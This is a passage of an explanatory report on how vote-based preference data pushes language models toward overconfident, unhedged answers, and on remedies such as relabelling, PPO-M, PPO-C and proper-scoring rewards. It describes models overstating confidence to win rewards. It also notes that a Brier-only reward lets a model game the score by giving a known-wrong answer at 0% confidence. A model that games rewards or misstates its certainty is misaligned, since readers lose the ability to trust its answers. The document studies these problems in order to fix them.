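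To separate some of the reasons people upvote a comment, the discussion site LessWrong has, since June 2022, let readers of new comment threads vote once on a comment's overall value and again on whether they agree with it. The forum post *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?* (david_reinstein, 2022) proposed the same system for the Effective Altruism Forum, a similar site, to stop votes from mixing agreement with a claim and appreciation of the contribution.

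A developer could train a reward model on the agreement votes alone, so that a pleasing style would count for less. But voters who take confidence as a sign of knowledge will probably both like "never" and agree with it. Agreement with a hedged answer is also ambiguous, because a voter who agrees with "I think not, but I'm not sure" might believe that the answer is no, or that the doubt is justified.

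The Effective Altruism Forum adopted agreement votes, and in the first year comments' agreement scores were strongly correlated with their ordinary vote scores. Readers may rate comments more highly because they agree with them, but true comments may also be more useful, and comments with more readers get more votes of both kinds. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how well people separate the two judgments. No known study has tested whether hedged comments do better under this system. Its main drawback is for voters, as critics on LessWrong complained that it was visually confusing and took mental effort.

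### Pairs that differ only in tone

A developer can also keep the forum votes as they are and add new preference pairs to the data. The two answers in each pair would make the same claim, but only one would be hedged. If the developer picks the winners at random, the reward model's loss on these pairs is lowest when it gives both versions the same score. With enough pairs, the reward gap between definitive and hedged wording should shrink towards zero. The developer doesn't need to know which answers are correct, but this method only protects whatever calibration the policy already has.

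To improve calibration, the labels have to depend on whether the claim is true. The plain version should win when the claim is right, and the hedged version when it is wrong. The reward model can't look up the truth of a new claim, so suppose it estimates a probability p that the claim is right. The reward gap that minimizes the loss is then

$$r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{hedged}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

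The gap is positive when the estimate is above 50% and negative when it is below. Training divides the gap by β, so the policy would switch abruptly between plain and hedged wording around 50%. At β = 0.05, an estimate of 60% multiplies the odds of plain wording by more than 3,000, and an estimate of 40% divides them by the same factor. A developer who wants hedges on every claim that is less than 80% likely to be right could count each pair with a wrong claim four times, which moves the switching point to 80%.

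Making the pairs takes care, because a rewrite can accidentally change the claim, for instance by softening "never" to "usually not". No known study has added such pairs to forum votes and measured the result.

### Checking and reversing labels

Where the right answer is known, a developer can remove or reverse the pairs in which voters preferred a wrong answer. Checking answers by hand is slow. Kabir and colleagues spent about 216 hours judging 517 ChatGPT answers, or about 25 minutes each. At that rate, checking both answers in each of the 100,000 training pairs from Hugging Face's guide would take about 83,000 hours. Software tests and current language models can check many answers faster, but they need a standard that covers exceptions like the one in the Git example. Checking also doesn't fix pairs in which both answers are right and voters chose the more confident one.

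Movva and colleagues tried a correction that takes less work and targets a preference instead of individual errors. In votes from LMArena, the site where visitors compare two chatbots, the strongest preference they found was against refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, though many refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests. They took up to 1,000 pairs of answers with the largest values for the refusal feature, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained a reward model on the altered data.

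On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer test of reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The original score was below the 25% expected from random choice, so training on the original votes had led the model to rate unsafe answers above safe ones. Accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly. The researchers tested only the reward model, so the gain may not carry over in full to a language model trained with it.

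Nobody has shown that relabelling corrects a bias towards certainty. Movva and colleagues flagged a possible problem in HH-RLHF, a set of ratings of chatbot answers, where answers lost 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question. They warned that a model might learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, but they did not change those labels.

Votes that favor certainty would be harder to correct than votes against refusals. A developer who wants a model to refuse toxic requests can reverse nearly every vote against such a refusal, but many definitive answers should win. Suppose the more definitive answer won 54 of 100 pairs. Reversing all 100 labels would give the hedged answer 54 wins, replacing one indiscriminate preference with another. Reversing four of the definitive answers' wins would leave each side with 50, but it would help calibration only if the developer chose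 pairs in which the definitive answer was wrong. Most of the Reddit questions in the study had no objectively correct answer, so the developer would often have no way to identify those pairs.

### Correcting the reward: PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections for reward models that favour high stated confidence. Neither needs known answers. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. As in their tests of existing reward models, the researchers made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each answer in a preference pair. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model with the loss

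$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_{\text{pref}},\text{high}) - R(y_{\text{pref}},\text{low})\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(y_{\text{rej}},\text{low}) - R(y_{\text{rej}},\text{high})\bigr)$$

The first term trains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers, and the second trains it to favour low confidence on rejected ones. This uses people's preferences as a proxy for correctness. The researchers reduced the number of doubtful cases by choosing pairs with a clear difference in quality scores. But with forum votes, a pair in which "No, it never does" got more votes than the correct answer would train the model to reward high confidence in a false claim.

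The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its scores during training. The researchers remove the confidence statement from an answer, let the reward model score the rest, and compare that score with a running average of recent scores:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is the running average, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. Suppose the running average is 1, and the policy produces one answer that scores 2 and another that scores 0.5.

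| Answer's own score | Reward at confidence 0.2 | Reward at confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (above average) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 (below average) | 0.8 | 0.1 |

PPO-C rewards high confidence in better answers and low confidence in worse ones. But the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, s, so the highest reward is always at one end of the scale. If an answer's expected score is slightly above average, the policy maximizes its reward by stating complete confidence. PPO-C can therefore discourage confidence in answers that the reward model scores poorly, but it gives the policy no incentive to state 70% confidence when 70% is accurate.

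Both methods lowered ECE. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without explaining its reasoning, with accuracy in brackets.

| Question set | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 (76.4%) | 0.121 (77.1%) | 0.046 (77.0%) |
| SciQ | 0.068 (91.1%) | 0.027 (89.8%) | 0.032 (90.6%) |
| GSM8K | 0.884 (11.0%) | 0.839 (11.9%) | 0.803 (10.5%) |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the confidence scores did not get much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this separation, fell on SciQ from 0.65 to 0.61 with PPO-M and 0.59 with PPO-C. On CommonsenseQA it stayed between 0.55 and 0.59. ECE seems to have fallen mostly because the model stated less confidence overall. The model remained highly overconfident on GSM8K, where it got about one problem in nine right.

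PPO-M and PPO-C had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Llama 3 got 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. But scores tended to drop as the researchers added the request for a confidence score to more of the training prompts, perhaps because the prompts became less varied.

Leng and colleagues also added the two PPO-M terms to the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO). For Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA, this cut ECE from 0.177 to 0.051. Almost half of that gain may have come from extra training, since ordinary DPO on the same additional data lowered ECE to 0.116. With direct answers, the confidence terms raised AUROC on all six question sets compared with the original DPO model, which the PPO versions did not do.

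### Rewarding accurate confidence

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best average score for stating an honest probability, so it avoids PPO-C's pull towards the ends of the scale. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic rule. If the model states confidence q, its reward is ln q when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets −0.61 on average by saying 70% and −0.76 by saying 90%. Because the reward for a wrong answer at 100% would be minus infinity, the researchers kept the confidence values slightly away from 0 and 1.

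During training, the model wrote an answer and then a confidence score, and the researchers rewarded only the score. This gave the model no incentive to change its answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, so the scores also became much more useful for finding errors.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. After training, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions. On CommonsenseQA, ECE rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

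Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested PPO-M and PPO-C on TriviaQA. The two methods had ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361, close to the 0.346 of the model without confidence training, and both had a lower AUROC than that model. The PPO-M and PPO-C models were also less accurate, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the results suggest that the gains Leng and colleagues measured may depend on the model or the questions.

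Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together. Their reward adds a point for a correct answer to a penalty based on the Brier score:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An honest model with a chance p of being right earns p² on average. This always rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

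The point for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the perfect score of 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24. Adding the point raises that average to 0.36 and leaves the deliberate error at 0. Under the logarithmic rule, the deliberate error would still score higher, because the honest answer would average −0.07 even with the added point. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this problem by not training the answers.

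Damani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare their method with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers. One test used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs so that the model would often have incomplete evidence.

| Measure | Before training | Correctness reward only | Correctness and Brier reward |
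|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Average ECE on six other question sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On mathematics problems, the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, and accuracy was again nearly equal (72.7% and 72.9%). On unfamiliar questions, the combined reward's ECE of 0.21 was much better than the correctness reward's 0.46, but still poor. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

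Some of the benefit came from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty, which made its HotpotQA responses longer (249 tokens on average, against 92). But the reward mattered more. Without the extra reasoning at test time, ECE was still only 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

Later papers have extended this approach. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score directly to the probabilities of the tokens that express confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same reward as Damani and colleagues by averaging over different attitudes to risk.

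That derivation shows how the reward relates to an answer's value to readers. Suppose a reader acts on an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t, gains 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong. A more cautious reader has a higher t and so loses more from an error. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, readers' net gain is half the reward in the formula. A model that maximizes the reward is therefore as useful as it can be to a group of readers with varying levels of caution.

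These methods are hard to use on forum questions, mainly because the trainer has to know whether each answer is right. Trainers can check answers to trivia, mathematics and many coding problems, but not to the Reddit questions on which voters favoured definitive answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that another language model or a reward model trained on human preferences could judge correctness instead. But a judge that missed errors, as human readers do, would teach the model being trained to overstate its confidence.

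The methods also train a model's stated numbers rather than its prose, so a model that can give "60%" when asked for its confidence may still write an unhedged statement when nobody asks. A developer could have the model turn low numbers into hedges, but no known study has tested whether this kind of training corrects the wording of a model trained on forum votes.

### Why a bonus for hedging would not restore calibration

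Adding a fixed reward for hedges would be simpler than any of these methods and would not require known answers, but it would apply equally to right and wrong answers. The model in the earlier example knows the subject of 50 questions, which it answers with 90% accuracy, and guesses on another 50, with 40% accuracy. The table compares that model's original wording with the effect of a reward gap of 0.16 in each direction, at β = 0.05.

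| | Bonus for definitive wording | Original wording | Bonus for hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive on known questions | 99% | 80% | 14% |
| Definitive on guesses | 86% | 20% | 1% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 4 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 3 of 65 | 25 of 65 | 59 of 65 |

With the bonus for hedging, nearly all answers include a hedge, whether they are right or wrong. Hedged answers are wrong 37% of the time, compared with 35% for all answers, so hedges barely help readers identify wrong answers.

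A bonus that exactly cancelled the voters' preference would only restore the original wording, in which 10 of the 35 wrong answers have no hedge. It would also be hard to set, because the preference probably varies in strength by subject, and an error of 0.16 in either direction would produce the results in one of the outer columns.

### What misplaced hedges cost readers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how people respond to well-placed and badly placed hedges. In their puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see the model's choice. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who judged whether the model had chosen the right piece and said whether they would accept its choice. The model had been right only about 36% of the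 time.

All messages in the main comparison described the chosen piece precisely. In one version, the researchers, who knew the correct piece, added hedges only to wrong choices. Participants accepted 34% of these hedged choices, compared with 59% when the same messages had no hedge. They accepted 74% of the right choices, compared with 79% in the version without hedges, a difference that could be due to chance.

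In another version, the researchers placed the hedges where GPT-4.1's own estimates were most uncertain. This put 29 hedges on wrong choices and 13 on right ones, so 69% of the hedges were justified. Since about 64% of all choices were wrong, placing hedges at random would have done almost as well. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the 13 right choices, but only from 57% to 41% on the 29 wrong ones, and the drop on the wrong choices was not statistically significant.

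Someone judging all 42 hedged choices would therefore have accepted about five fewer wrong ones and about five fewer right ones. Thirteen choices are too few to estimate the harm precisely, and participants judged recordings with nothing at stake. But the result agrees with the capital-city game, in which needless hedges on right answers also lowered people's accuracy.

The precise descriptions helped even without hedges. Participants accepted 78% of the wrong choices and 79% of the right ones when they saw the model's original messages, which often just repeated the person's vague wording. When Poelitz and colleagues added a description of the chosen piece, participants accepted 57% of the wrong choices and still accepted 79% of the right ones. The messages sounded no less confident, but participants could now compare the piece with the one they had in mind. The exception in the Git answer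 also gives its reader something to check, but a reward based only on stated confidence and correctness gives a model no credit for including it.
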